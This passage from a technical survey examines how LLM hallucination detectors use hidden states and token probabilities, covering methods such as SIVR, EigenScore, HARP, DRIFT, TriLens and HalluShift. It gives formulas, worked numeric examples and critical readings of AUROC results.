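In the first, Σ<sub>*t*</sub> is the covariance matrix of the token's hidden states *h* across all layers, and α is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Each eigenvalue λ measures how spread out the hidden states are along one of several perpendicular directions, so the sum is the logarithm of a kind of volume.

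The second measure, circular variance, scales each layer's vector to length 1, averages the results and subtracts the length of the average from 1. In the example above, (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average, (0.7, 0.7), has a length of 0.99, so the circular variance is 0.01. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0.29. Both measures compare every layer with every other, so unlike distances between successive layers, they don't depend on the order of the layers.

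SIVR adds the token's entropy and ten principal components of the hidden states, which are the ten combinations of their values that vary most. A small transformer then processes these features for the whole answer in order. In Srey and colleagues' example, "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the first measure jumps at "Portugal" (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde), a jump that an average over the sentence would hide.

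SIVR had a mean AUROC of 0.795 across twelve datasets and three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B), compared with 0.764 for the best competitor, a detector trained on attention weights and token probabilities. At a threshold that caught 95% of the positive class, the share of false alarms was 57% for SIVR and 65% for that competitor. The labels came from exact matching or, on some datasets, ROUGE-L, which may favour a detector that can pick up an answer's length.

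An ablation with Ministral-8B shows what each group of features contributes:

| Features for each token | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 0.755 |
| Ten principal components | 0.747 |
| Two measures of spread | 0.713 |
| Two measures of spread and entropy | 0.763 |
| All of SIVR's features | 0.781 |

The two measures of spread, which give two numbers per token, scored within about four points of the whole hidden state, so they keep much of the useful information. Srey and colleagues group entropy with these measures as "internal variance", although entropy is an output signal. Adding entropy to the two measures raised the score by five points. The table has no row for the hidden state with only entropy added, so we can't tell from it how much entropy and spread each contribute to the full detector.

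The same uncertainty affects SIVR's most promising result. When Srey and colleagues trained and tested on different datasets, the AUROC fell by 22 points with whole hidden states, to 0.49, and by 12 points with the three-number internal variance, to 0.61, which is still weak. A probe with thousands of inputs can learn features that help only on one task, which is harder with three inputs. Entropy may also explain part of the difference, because it is defined the same way for every task.

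### Distance to right and wrong answers

Another approach compares a new answer with earlier ones. The centroid of a group is the average of its vectors. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, turn the distances from a hidden state *x* to the centroid of right answers, μ<sub>R</sub>, and that of wrong answers, μ<sub>W</sub>, into a confidence score:

$$\text{conf}(x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_R\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_R\rVert}+e^{-\lVert x-\mu_W\rVert}}$$

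Suppose the answer "Sydney" has the hidden state (2, 3), right answers centre on (5, 7) and wrong ones on (2, −1). The distance to the right answers is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and to the wrong ones 4, so the confidence is *e*<sup>−5</sup>/(*e*<sup>−5</sup> + *e*<sup>−4</sup>), or 0.27. Multiplying all the vectors by ten would reduce the confidence almost to zero, but it would not change the ranking of the answers by confidence, so the AUROC would stay the same.

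This method still needs labels, but only to compute the two averages, or centroids. Points at equal distance from the centroids form a flat boundary, like a linear probe's. Cho and colleagues found that the two methods differed by at most 0.02 in AUROC after they used the labels to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions.

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much a group of answers normally varies in each direction:

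$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

If right answers have a standard deviation of 4 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, a gap of 4 counts as 1 along the first dimension and as 4 along the second, where a gap that large is far more unusual.

However, a correct answer about an obscure subject may also lie far from the centre. The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate too. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse when there are fewer answers than dimensions, so detectors must simplify the matrix or shorten the vectors first.

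In Srey and colleagues' comparison, one baseline computed Mahalanobis distances at every layer, averaged them over the tokens and added the probability of the whole answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, its mean AUROC was 0.746, against 0.767 for SAPLMA on the raw hidden states. Reducing the hidden states to distances had therefore discarded useful information that the answer's probability did not replace.

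### Eigenvalues of several sampled answers

The statistics so far need only one answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, ask the model the same question ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Their EigenScore takes one hidden state from each of the *K* answers, usually that of the last token in the middle layer, and computes the covariance matrix Σ between the answers:

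$$E=\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

Here the λ are the eigenvalues of Σ + α*I*, with α set to 0.001. If all the answers mean the same, their vectors nearly coincide and most eigenvalues are close to zero, which makes the score very low. For example, if two answers' vectors each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.991 and 0.011 and the score is −1.91. If the covariance is 0, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. Unlike a comparison of words, the method can in principle treat "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" as the same answer.

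On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.804 with LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.748 for word overlap between the sampled answers and 0.641 for perplexity. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore (0.836 against 0.827), and it needs only one answer per question. Hidden states from the middle layers worked clearly better than those from the first or last layers, and the last token worked better than an average over tokens.

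Like entropy, EigenScore can miss errors that the model makes confidently. If a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, ten samples will all be "Sydney" 74% of the time. At the sampling temperature of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used, this rises to 99% if "Canberra" has the remaining 3%. The hidden-state vectors then agree, so EigenScore is low and doesn't flag the error. Although EigenScore uses hidden states, much of the variation it measures comes from the token probabilities used for sampling.

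To reduce such errors, Chen and colleagues clipped the highest and lowest 0.2% of values in the second-to-last layer, because they suspected that these extreme values made the model overconfident. Clipping raised the AUROC on CoQA from 0.793 to 0.804.

They also use the word "embedding" confusingly, both for the model's hidden states and for vectors from a separate encoder, nli-roberta-large. They applied this encoder to the finished answers and the references to decide which answers were correct. The survey of related work in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) likewise covers both methods that follow hidden states through the generating model's layers and methods that work on embeddings of responses.

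A separate encoder provides a different signal, because its vector for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" doesn't depend on which model wrote the sentence or how confident that model was. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 54% accuracy when trained on vectors from one such encoder, BERT, and 71% when trained on OPT's hidden states.

### What the geometric statistics respond to

A statistic that rises for wrong answers may be responding to another property that wrong answers share. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* They used a template to write responses, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438," to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and counting repeated words. They then changed one property of a response at a time and ran the result through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

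They computed three statistics. The hidden score measures how widely the vectors of a text's tokens spread. It is the log-determinant from EigenScore, applied to the tokens of a single text and divided by the number of tokens. Matrix entropy divides the same eigenvalues by their sum and takes the entropy of those shares. The attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself, so it does not use hidden states directly. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each change, with all three subjects combined unless stated otherwise.

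| Change to the response | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all subjects | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Added "maybe" or "probably" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
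| Repeated, contradictory answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Yeats and colleagues conclude that all three statistics track factual errors but that each also responds to other faults. The evidence that they track factual errors is strong only for multiplication. Each figure is the best result from 32 layers, so a value of 0.53 could easily be due to chance.

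The evidence for the second part is clearer. The hidden score and the attention score change much more for an irrelevant answer than for a false one, and both give contradictory responses safer scores than correct ones. Matrix entropy gives contradictory responses riskier scores than correct ones, perhaps partly because of length. Its maximum grows with the number of tokens. The contradictory responses are longer than the correct ones, and the shortened responses, on which it performs worst, are shorter.

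Combining the subjects makes detection worse because the statistics differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a threshold that works for multiplication does not work for history. To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues compared each response with six altered copies, made by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 to the number in the response. They subtracted the mean of the copies' statistics from the original value and divided by the standard deviation of the copies' statistics. A correct response should have a lower value than its altered copies, whatever the subject.

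For the mildest errors across all subjects, this raised the AUROC of the hidden score and matrix entropy by 40 points, to 0.96, and that of the attention score by 34 points, to 0.89. The method requires finding the answer within the text and inventing plausible alternatives, which is easy for numbers but harder for explanations. A detector could make the same comparison with token probabilities, by checking whether 2438 is more probable than 2433 or 2440. The gain is therefore not evidence that hidden states contain anything the probabilities lack.

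The best layer depended more on the subject than on the statistic. For wrong numbers, it was layer 30 or 31 in multiplication and mostly 14 to 16 in the other two subjects. In slides on the study, Yeats and colleagues also report the best layers for probes that detect wrong values in tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. For four 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family, the probes' AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.87, and the best layer was 5 for one model, 10 for two and 30 for the fourth. So a developer may need to search for the best layer again even after fine-tuning the same model.

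## How hidden states determine token probabilities, and what is lost on the way

If the final hidden state determines the token probabilities, then according to information theory, output signals add nothing for an ideal detector that can use the whole vector. They may still help other detectors.

### The last step

For a hidden state *h* with *d* numbers, the rule is

$$p=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W\,\operatorname{norm}(h)\big),\qquad \operatorname{norm}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

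Here *W* is the unembedding matrix. The normalisation divides *h* by the root mean square of its entries, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight from γ. Llama and Qwen models use this version, while GPT-2 also subtracts the mean. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that the division places every hidden state on the surface of a sphere, which preserves its direction but not its length. Doubling every number in *h* therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged.

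Let *Y* record whether the answer is right. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *h*) is the average amount by which knowing *h* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The information that *h* and *p* jointly give about *Y* can be split in two ways:

$$I(Y;h,p)=I(Y;h)+I(Y;p\mid h)=I(Y;p)+I(Y;h\mid p)$$

Since *h* fixes *p*, the term *I*(*Y*; *p* | *h*) is zero, which leaves

$$I(Y;h)=I(Y;p)+I(Y;h\mid p)\;\geq\; I(Y;p)$$

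The next-token distribution *p* is computed from the full final hidden state *h* at the same position, so it cannot hold more information about correctness *Y* than *h* does. This follows from the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information. A test of redundancy tries to estimate the difference, which is the conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *h* | *p*).

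The gap may be small if the detector has every probability. Writing *w*<sub>*i*</sub> for the row of *W* that belongs to token *i*,

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(w_i-w_j)\cdot\operatorname{norm}(h)$$

The log ratio of any two tokens' probabilities gives one linear equation in the normalised hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, the state has 4,096 unknowns and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so anyone with the unembedding matrix and the full list of probabilities can normally solve for the state. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, proved that even without the matrix, the probabilities determine the state up to a linear transformation. They also trained a network to reconstruct hidden prompts from the probabilities. It recovered 24% of the prompts given to Llama-2-7B Chat word for word using the probabilities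 at one position, and 51% using 64 positions.

Most of the loss therefore happens later, when an interface returns only the top 20 tokens or a detector reduces the probabilities to their entropy. Published comparisons of the two signals usually compare a hidden-state vector of thousands of numbers with a few summary statistics of the token probabilities, so they are weak evidence of what the full distribution contains.

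### Why probabilities can still help a detector

The inequality does not apply once a detector has reduced the hidden state to a few statistics. For example, Srey and colleagues' two measures of spread do not determine the entropy, and adding the entropy improved their detector. The inequality also does not apply to a probe on one token's state at a middle layer, because later layers bring in information from other tokens before the model computes its probabilities.

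A simple probe may be unable to compute a quantity such as entropy even from the full final hidden state. Suppose a model has only two words, with logits *x* and 0. Its entropy is 0.37 nats at *x* = −2, 0.69 at *x* = 0 and 0.37 again at *x* = 2. A linear probe's score can only rise or fall steadily with *x*, so it cannot peak at *x* = 0. A larger network could learn this curve, but to compute the entropy of Llama-3-8B's token probabilities, it would have to reproduce the effect of an unembedding matrix with 525 million entries, perhaps from a few thousand labelled answers.

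*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalises this problem by counting only the information that a given family of classifiers can extract. By that measure, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does, so the data processing inequality need not hold. As with HALT's engineered features, such computation only makes existing information easier to use, as *Data Checklist* (2024) also notes. A gain from adding entropy to a linear probe might therefore disappear with a more flexible classifier. However, a flexible classifier can compute the target itself, which makes it hard to tell what the hidden states already represented. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gives this as a reason for preferring linear classifiers.

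Sampling adds information that the hidden state lacks, namely which token was chosen. The state before a word is the same whether the system draws "Sydney" or "Canberra", so a probe on that state gives both answers the same score. The log-probability of the chosen token can still separate them, at least weakly. This advantage disappears if the system always picks the most probable token, because the state then determines the choice. It also shrinks if the probe uses the hidden state at the next position, which the model computes with the chosen token as input.

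### What the output matrix barely uses

A hidden state can also hold information that the probabilities lack. Take the two-word model again, with hidden states of two numbers, and let *x* be the first number after normalisation. The matrix ignores the second number. With ε set to zero and both weights in γ set to one, four hidden states give these results:

| Hidden state | Root mean square | *x* | Probability of the first word | Entropy (nats) |
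|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.58 | 1.26 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| (2, −1) | 1.58 | 1.26 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| (4, 2) | 3.16 | 1.26 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| (2, 3) | 2.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The first two states give identical probabilities, so the sign of the second number doesn't affect the output. If right answers had the state (2, 1) and wrong ones (2, −1), a probe would separate them perfectly while every output signal scored 0.5. The size of the second number does affect the output. Raising it from 1 to 3 increases the root mean square, which shrinks *x* and flattens the distribution, but the first word remains the most probable however large the second number becomes.

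Real unembedding matrices have directions that behave much like the second number. A singular value decomposition finds them. It splits the space of hidden states into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix amplifies a state along that direction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, the singular values drop almost to zero at about the 755th direction. The directions after the drop form the near-null space.

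These directions do have a small direct effect on the logits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) estimated the number of dimensions in GPT-2 Small's hidden states from the model's outputs. At the default 16-bit precision, it found 757 of the 768 dimensions. At 64-bit precision it found all 768, although the last dozen or so were much weaker than the rest. Rounding therefore accounts for part of the information missing from the probabilities.

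### Entropy neurons

A neuron is one unit of a layer's feed-forward network. When active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state. Training penalises large weights, yet some neurons in GPT-2's last layer put large weights into directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues showed that these "entropy neurons" work through the normalisation, as in the change from (2, 1) to (2, 3).

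Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. Then they repeated the test with the divisor in the normalisation held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two tests gave similar results. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with a constant divisor, and for some only a small fraction remained. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including Llama-2-7B.

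Entropy neurons seem to guard against overconfidence. When GPT-2 Small processed the same 100-token passage twice, fixing one of these neurons at its average activation from the first pass reduced the entropy of the next-token predictions in the second pass by up to 70%. The neuron's normal activity slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

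Part of the near-null space is therefore already reflected in the entropy, so a probe that responds to the size of a state's near-null component may be measuring an output signal indirectly.

The mechanism can also make entropy a worse guide to errors. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied models that answer from supplied documents. These models use induction heads, which are attention heads that copy patterns from earlier text. Disabling the five strongest induction heads on correct answers raised entropy, so these heads normally make the model more confident. But it also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons in all three models tested, and disabling those neurons lowered entropy. Copying a correct answer from a document therefore also activates neurons that raise entropy, which partly offsets the effect of the induction heads.

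Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found related signals in Gemma-2-2B using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of learned features. Only 0.4% of the features near the model's output had more than a fifth of their weight in the last ten singular directions. Three quarters of those were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which is unusual for sparse autoencoder features. Removing some of them changed the output entropy far more than removing random features did, and for the pair with the strongest effect, the change was much smaller when the team froze the divisor. Removing others had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suspect that these carry other internal signals, so entropy regulation probably does not account for everything in the near-null space.

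### HARP and the "reasoning subspace"

In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a detector from the part of the hidden state that the unembedding matrix barely uses. They kept roughly the last 5% of the matrix's singular directions and measured each token's final hidden state along them. A small neural network turned these measurements into a score for each token, and the highest token score became the answer's score. They labelled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.7 or a learned measure of similarity to the reference exceeded 0.5.

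On TriviaQA, the detector had an AUROC of 0.93 with both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.83 and 0.76 for perplexity. On three other question sets, it scored between 0.84 and 0.89. Hu and colleagues also replaced the chosen directions with an equal number of random singular directions or of unprojected hidden-state features:

| AUROC | Qwen, NQ-Open | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, NQ-Open | Llama, TruthfulQA |
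|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.765 | 0.644 | 0.503 | 0.714 |
| Unprojected features | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.735 |
| Random directions | 0.676 | 0.686 | 0.595 | 0.758 |
| Least-used directions (HARP) | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.885 |

The least-used directions did much better than the same number of other directions, which is good evidence that they help predict errors. It is less clear that they do better than the whole hidden state, which the comparison did not include. None of the six competing methods learns from labelled answers, so some of HARP's lead over them could come from supervision. The test set also included every question the model had failed in all ten attempts, while the training set had none of these. Errors on such questions may be easier to detect than errors on questions the model sometimes gets right.

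Hu and colleagues call these directions the "reasoning subspace" and the rest the "semantic subspace". They compare the model to a person who thinks before speaking, and argue that the unembedding matrix outputs the words and discards the thinking. Their formula for the logits, *Wh*, leaves out the normalisation, through which entropy neurons affect the output. To test their account, they removed the least-used directions from the matrix and found that the model's chosen tokens kept their top ranks. This test could not have detected the effect of entropy neurons, because dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

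*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) had already found a different use for this part of the hidden state. It studied the last 5% of singular directions in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention, so when no token is useful to a head, most of its attention goes to the first token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early layer marks that token with a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the least-used directions.

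Cancedda then swapped this part of the hidden states between unrelated texts, leaving the first token unchanged. The swap had little effect on next-token prediction, but removing the same part from the first token alone clearly damaged it. If these directions held the reasoning behind each text's next word, the swap should have damaged prediction too. Cancedda used ordinary web text and older models, so the result does not rule out some reasoning content in HARP's models. It does show that the directions have at least one important function unrelated to reasoning.

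As further evidence, Hu and colleagues report that vectors from Qwen2.5-7B's last three layers lie more in the least-used directions than those from its first three, but entropy neurons in the last layer could contribute to this pattern. They also asked a model for the capital of Epsilon, a fictitious city. Removing a few of the least-used directions from an early layer replaced an invented name with a vaguer answer, while removing 64 of them produced another invented name, "Elea". One question is not enough to establish what these directions do. Most of the benchmark questions also ask for facts and need little reasoning, so a neutral name such as "near-null component" fits the evidence better.

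### The argument for intermediate layers

HARP looks for lost information at the last layer, but Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that a detector should look at earlier layers. They suggest that middle layers hold signals of the model's confidence, which the last few layers discard because these signals do not help to predict the next token. Their detector is a small transformer that takes the hidden states of one layer as input. They trained it on answers that GPT-4o had labelled.

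On WebQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then gradually declined. It peaked around layer 14 of 32 for Llama-2-7B and layer 28 of 35 for Gemma-3-4B. On four question sets with Qwen2.5-7B, detectors that used only the question reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.87, and those that also used the answer's tokens reached 0.87 to 0.94. These figures use the best layer for each setting, so they may be slightly optimistic.

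The decline after the middle layers probably means that the signal has become harder for a small detector to use, not that the model has discarded it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different input texts give a transformer different hidden states. It reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the hidden states. Running the reconstructed text through the model again recovers every middle layer. Whether the signal is lost or only harder to use makes little difference when building a detector, but it matters for the claim that hidden states hold information about correctness that later stages have destroyed.

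Bhatnagar and colleagues also expect the gap between hidden states and output to widen in larger models. As model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters, their detector's AUROC rose on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, but stayed level on WebQuestions. Their other measure, the average accuracy as a system rejects more and more answers, rose by 12.7 points on MMLU-Pro, but it tends to rise whenever the model gets more answers right. These results are weak evidence about the gap because they did not measure how well output signals performed at each size.

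They caution that the method detects a lack of knowledge but not logical errors or false beliefs learned from the training data. They did not test these kinds of error separately.

### Reading every layer through the output matrix

A detector can also apply the last step of the model to earlier layers. This technique, the logit lens, normalises an intermediate vector, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and applies the softmax, which gives the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compute three entropies at every layer, one for the update from attention, one for the update from the feed-forward network and one for the hidden state after both. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so this gives 96 numbers.

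These features lie between the two signals. They are computed from internal vectors, most of which the final probabilities do not reveal, but each feature is the entropy of a distribution over the vocabulary. In the last layer, this entropy equals that of the model's actual next-token distribution. Like the model's last step, the lens cannot detect the sign of a near-null component.

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on four datasets, for 12 settings in total. Each dataset had 10,000 examples, half of them labelled as hallucinations. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 settings for a small neural network trained on different sets of entropies.

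| Entropies at every layer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.868 |
| Hidden state and feed-forward update | 0.893 |
| Hidden state and attention update | 0.897 |
| All three | 0.909 |
| All three, plus disagreement between the two updates | 0.911 |

Using all three sets of entropies beat using the hidden state's alone in every setting, by 2 to 7 points. The larger number of inputs does not explain this. Repeating the hidden state's entropies three times barely changed a linear probe's AUROC. When the team compressed all three sets to one number per layer, a neural network still beat the hidden state's entropies in 11 of the 12 settings. The two updates therefore add information that the entropy of their sum does not capture.

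The ablation does not test the output entropy alone, but a separate analysis of single layers provides some of the missing evidence. With Llama-3-8B, the hidden state's entropy was most informative at the last layer on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Entropy at that layer is an ordinary output signal, and it had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.86, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 for the full detector. Training may explain part of the difference, because the single entropy was used directly as a score, without training.

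TriLens also beat a SAPLMA probe on raw hidden states in 11 of the 12 settings. Its entropies contain no information that isn't already in the model's internal vectors, but they probably make the relevant information easier to learn from 8,000 training examples.

The high scores may partly reflect how the datasets were made. The team ran existing question-and-answer texts through the models, and some of the best single layers were surprisingly early. In Gemma-2-9B, the hidden state's entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 on HaluEval in the second of 42 layers and 0.75 on SQuAD2.0 in the third. A model is unlikely to have checked a fact against a passage by then. The scores more likely reflect differences in wording between the right and wrong examples, and Quevedo and colleagues had already suspected such a pattern in HaluEval. Yang and colleagues found that the last or second-to-last layers were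 the most informative on TriviaQA, where the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

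## Joining both sets of features in one classifier

The simplest way to use both signals is concatenation: put all the features into one list and train a single classifier on it. If *s* holds an answer's output features and *h* its hidden state, a logistic regression on both computes

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_s\cdot s\,+\,w_h\cdot h\,+\,b)}}$$

Setting the weights in *w*<sub>*s*</sub> to zero gives the ordinary probe, so extra features can't make the best possible classifier worse. In practice, they can still reduce performance, because the classifier has to estimate its weights from a limited number of labelled answers.

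### A few numbers beside thousands

One difficulty in joining the two sets is that their features can have different scales. Training usually penalises the sum of the squared weights to discourage overfitting. If one feature varies by about 0.1 between answers and another by about 10, the first needs a weight 100 times as large to have the same effect on the score, and its penalty is 10,000 times as large. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

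Many detectors also shorten the hidden state, because standardising leaves the number of features unchanged. *Grounding Probes*, which uses hidden states alone, standardises vectors of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, reduces them to their principal components and applies a logistic regression. All three steps are linear, so after training they merge into one weighted sum of the original numbers, which takes less than half a millisecond to compute.

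It is safer to shorten the hidden state before adding the output features. Five standardised output features account for only 5 of the 4,101 units of variance in the joined list, about 0.1%, so reducing the whole list to its principal components could easily discard them.

Overfitting is harder to fix. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can normally fit any labelling of 4,096 answers perfectly, even a random one. Once the hidden states alone classify every training answer correctly, entropy can't reduce the number of training errors any further, so the classifier may give entropy little weight even though it might help on new answers. So if concatenating the features doesn't improve detection, that is only weak evidence that the two signals are redundant.

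One alternative is to train several detectors separately and combine their scores. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) compared the two approaches on models that take images as well as text, in a setting with far more hidden dimensions than training examples. Ensembles of detectors consistently beat a single classifier trained on the joined features. The experiment combined hidden states with attention features, not token probabilities, but the problem of having too many dimensions for the number of examples is the same. Adding the attention features helped in some settings, but hidden states alone often did better on one benchmark, MMMU-Pro.

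### Adding hidden states to a probability classifier

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, carried out an early test of concatenation. They began with 20 output features, ten from the answer's tokens and the same ten from the question's:

- the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the entropy
- the same four summaries of the negative log-probability
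- the mean and standard deviation of the token probability

They trained a random forest on these features. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. They then added the middle layer's hidden states for the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. For Llama-2-7B, this increased the number of features from 20 to 8,212.

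To reduce the number of features again, Liu and colleagues kept all 20 output features and selected 300 hidden dimensions, 100 each by Lasso regression (a linear model whose penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero), mutual information with the label, and correlation with the label. The selection matters because their forest considers only 45 randomly drawn features at each split. A draw from the remaining 320 features includes about three output features on average, whereas about nine in ten draws from all 8,212 would include none.

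They tested the classifiers on TriviaQA, CoQA, French-to-English translation and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. For the first three, they labelled an answer correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. MMLU answers are single letters, so the output features were just the four letters' probabilities and their entropy. The table gives the AUROC without and with hidden states.

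| Task | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.866 → 0.882 | 0.811 → 0.897 | 0.861 → 0.874 | 0.038 |
| CoQA | 0.737 → 0.762 | 0.667 → 0.807 | 0.737 → 0.769 | 0.066 |
| Translation | 0.829 → 0.855 | 0.724 → 0.779 | 0.724 → 0.745 | 0.034 |
| MMLU | 0.776 → 0.833 | 0.698 → 0.719 | 0.793 → 0.830 | 0.038 |

Hidden states helped in all 12 settings. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. A model trained perfectly to predict whether an answer is correct would output a probability that captures everything its input reveals about correctness. Language models are trained to predict the next token instead, so their probabilities are not guaranteed to capture all of that information.

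The averages depend heavily on Llama-2-7B. On the three tasks with free-form answers, its gains ranged from 0.055 to 0.140, compared with 0.013 to 0.032 for the other two models. Something other than Llama-2's internal signals of error may explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues ran Llama-2's answers through Gemma-7B and used Gemma's probabilities and hidden states instead, the AUROC was even higher on all three tasks (0.925 on TriviaQA). Perhaps Llama-2's wrong answers had a recognisable length or format, which can inflate a detector's score when the labels come from word overlap.

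The comparison has two other weaknesses. The forest with hidden states had 150 trees of up to eight levels, while the forest with only output features had 100 trees of up to four levels, so the difference in size might account for part of the gain. Liu and colleagues also did not train a forest on hidden states alone. Their results are therefore good evidence that hidden states add something to 20 summaries of the probabilities, but don't show whether the probabilities add anything to hidden states.

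Better ranking did not always come with better calibration. With the same correction applied to both classifiers' scores, adding hidden states lowered calibration error in six of the nine free-form settings and raised it in three.

### Adding probabilities to layer statistics

In HalluShift, Dasgupta and colleagues started from the internal side. Their detector never receives a raw hidden state, only summaries of how the vectors change between layers, which avoids most of the size problem. It works in five steps:

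1. The language model writes an answer of up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most probable token.
2. The detector computes its Wasserstein distances and cosine similarities between layers.
3. It records the highest and lowest probability in the vocabulary at each position and derives its output features from these two sequences, along with a normalised entropy.
4. A small neural network compresses each group of features separately, then merges the results in a shared layer.
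5. A final unit gives a risk score between 0 and 1.

The output features include the lowest top-token probability in the answer, the number of tokens below a probability threshold, and the average change in the top probability from one token to the next. The last feature responds to a sudden loss of confidence. For top probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 and 0.99, the changes are 0, 0.49 and 0.49, so the average is 0.33.

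Another feature, the maximum spread, is probably much less useful. It is the largest gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely tokens at any position, which is effectively the highest top-token probability in the answer. Most answers contain at least one near-certain token, such as the second half of a familiar name, so the value would be close to 1 for both right and wrong answers.

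Dasgupta and colleagues trained the detector on three quarters of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They labeled the answers using BLEURT, a learned measure of how similar an answer is to the reference.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.899 | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.851 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.930 | 0.992 | 0.904 | 0.877 |

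With Llama-2-7B, the best earlier method, HaloScope, scored between 0.76 and 0.79 on the first three datasets but beat HalluShift on TyDi QA with 0.94. HaloScope learns from unlabelled answers, so training on labels may explain some of HalluShift's lead. HalluShift's score of 0.992 on TriviaQA is surprisingly high for a detector that doesn't check facts, and may mean that many of the wrong answers had an obvious fault, such as a malformed response.

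The ablation on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B is the most informative part of the study because it adds output features to a detector that already has internal ones.

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein distances | 0.815 |
| Wasserstein distances and cosine similarities | 0.846 |
| Wasserstein distances and output features | 0.885 |
| All three | 0.899 |

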